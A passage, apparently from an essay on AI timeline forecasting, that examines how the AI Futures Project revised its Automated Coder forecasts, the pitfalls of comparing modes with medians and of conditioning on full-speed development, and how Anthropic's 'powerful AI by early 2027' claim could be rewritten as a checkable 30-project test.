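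Kokotajlo changed his view of which measurement would show that an Automated Coder exists, but kept the same definition of the term. That is a legitimate reason to revise a forecast, but it's different from learning that AI is improving faster, and readers can't tell from the two dates alone which happened. A forecaster can separate them by recalculating the old forecast with only the requirement changed. It also helps to publish a second forecast for a fixed measurement, such as the date on which a model first reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours on a named version of METR's tests, because later changes of mind about the Automated Coder wouldn't affect it.

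A forecast about horizons needs to name the test used to measure them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress, roughly as much as Kokotajlo's whole revision.

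By August, the AI Futures Project doubted that any particular horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It now prefers "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that it would be 20 with an Automated Coder. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and he thought it doubled every five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

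With this method, the requirement matters less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The group has a clearer target than before but is less sure how long it will take to reach it, because the current uplift is very uncertain. METR's study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low, while a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, which is probably too high. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4.

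The group also uses the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence, but it's a fairly weak reason because the same people chose the numbers for each method and already had dates in mind. They admit they may have been subconsciously biased. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had also seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his final numbers for that method.

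Sometimes a forecast seems to change only because people compare different statistics. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI automating its own development in 2027. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group saw 2027 as close to the most likely year, although Kokotajlo's median had already moved later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that a newspaper had compared the old most likely year with a new median.

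Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028 and 14 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until the end of 2029. A reporter who quoted the most likely year last year and the 50 per cent date this year would announce a delay of more than two years, even though the forecaster hadn't changed her mind.

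### Forecasts that assume full speed

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. The group then decided to make all its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

This condition differs from the one in the expert panel's forecast. "If AGI arrives before 2100" is about the result, and it excludes futures in which AGI comes later or never. "If development goes as fast as feasible" is about what companies and governments do, so it helps people decide whether to slow AI down. Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasts of this kind. They point out that officials can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a given policy would change that chance.

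However, a forecast that assumes AI development continues at full speed is hard to prove wrong. If no Automated Coder exists by 2030, the forecasters can say that someone slowed down. They might say so already, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. In a conditional bet, everyone usually gets their money back if the condition isn't met. Forecasters could similarly specify, for example, that the forecast is void if the leading company stops training its largest models for more than three months in total, but that it still counts if the pauses are shorter.

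Readers who want to know what will happen also need to know how likely a slowdown is. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 per cent chance of being reached by 2030 at full speed and a 20 per cent chance with a long pause, and thinks a long pause is 30 per cent likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 per cent. The 60 per cent figure applies only if there is no long pause, so a headline that quoted it as the overall forecast would be wrong.

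Conditional forecasts can also show which evidence would change people's minds. In a study reported by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI progress would be to accelerate threefold if certain results came in. Both groups thought it would be informative if AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. They agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, since many already expected that by 2027. They disagreed more about what it would mean if an expert panel concluded that AI can replace human researchers, so even people who accept a panel's verdict may draw different conclusions from it.

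### Rewriting one forecast

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one, along with predictions for the years before then. It restates the prediction so that events could prove it true or false, and gives the restated version about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

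One could turn Amodei's definition, with its Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields and its tasks lasting up to weeks, into the following question:

*By 31 March 2027, will a company have an AI system that does at least as well as a leading researcher on at least 24 of 30 projects?*

It would need these rules:

- **Projects:** There are six each in biology, mathematics, programming, engineering and writing. A winner of a major prize in the field has already finished each project, in two to four weeks, but hasn't published it. An organisation with no stake in AI companies picks the projects after the company has fixed its system.
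- **Help:** The company uses the same model and harness throughout. The system may ask the organisers questions for up to an hour per project.
- **Judging:** Three specialists compare the two results without knowing which is the machine's. The system must succeed in at least four projects in every field, so brilliance at mathematics can't make up for failure in biology.
- **Deadline:** Unreleased systems count if they were complete by 31 March, and the judges have until 30 June to decide.
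- **No trial:** If no company submits a system, the answer is "untested" rather than "no".

This version leaves out a lot, including the millions of fast copies in Amodei's description. It covers five fields instead of most of them. The organisers choose the projects, so it doesn't test the ability to pick which problem to work on, which is much of what makes a great scientist. The projects also last only two to four weeks, while most Nobel Prizes are for work that took years.

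Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are valuable even when they are unlikely. If a rewritten question only adds requirements, the forecaster's probability should fall. This one also drops some, such as speed, so the probability could rise or fall. The 6 per cent forecast from Redwood Research applies only to that author's wording, and we can't compare it directly with Anthropic's confidence in a looser claim.

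The rewriting can also give a forecaster an excuse. *AI 2027* predicted how much attention the public would pay to AI, as measured by a particular survey, and this was the scenario's biggest error. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. A reader replied that the prediction was wrong in substance as well as by the survey's measure, and that people who follow AI closely are bad judges of what everyone else notices. One of the authors agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the group's impressions. Anthropic could avoid a similar argument by accepting or correcting the wording of the 30-project question before anyone runs the trial.
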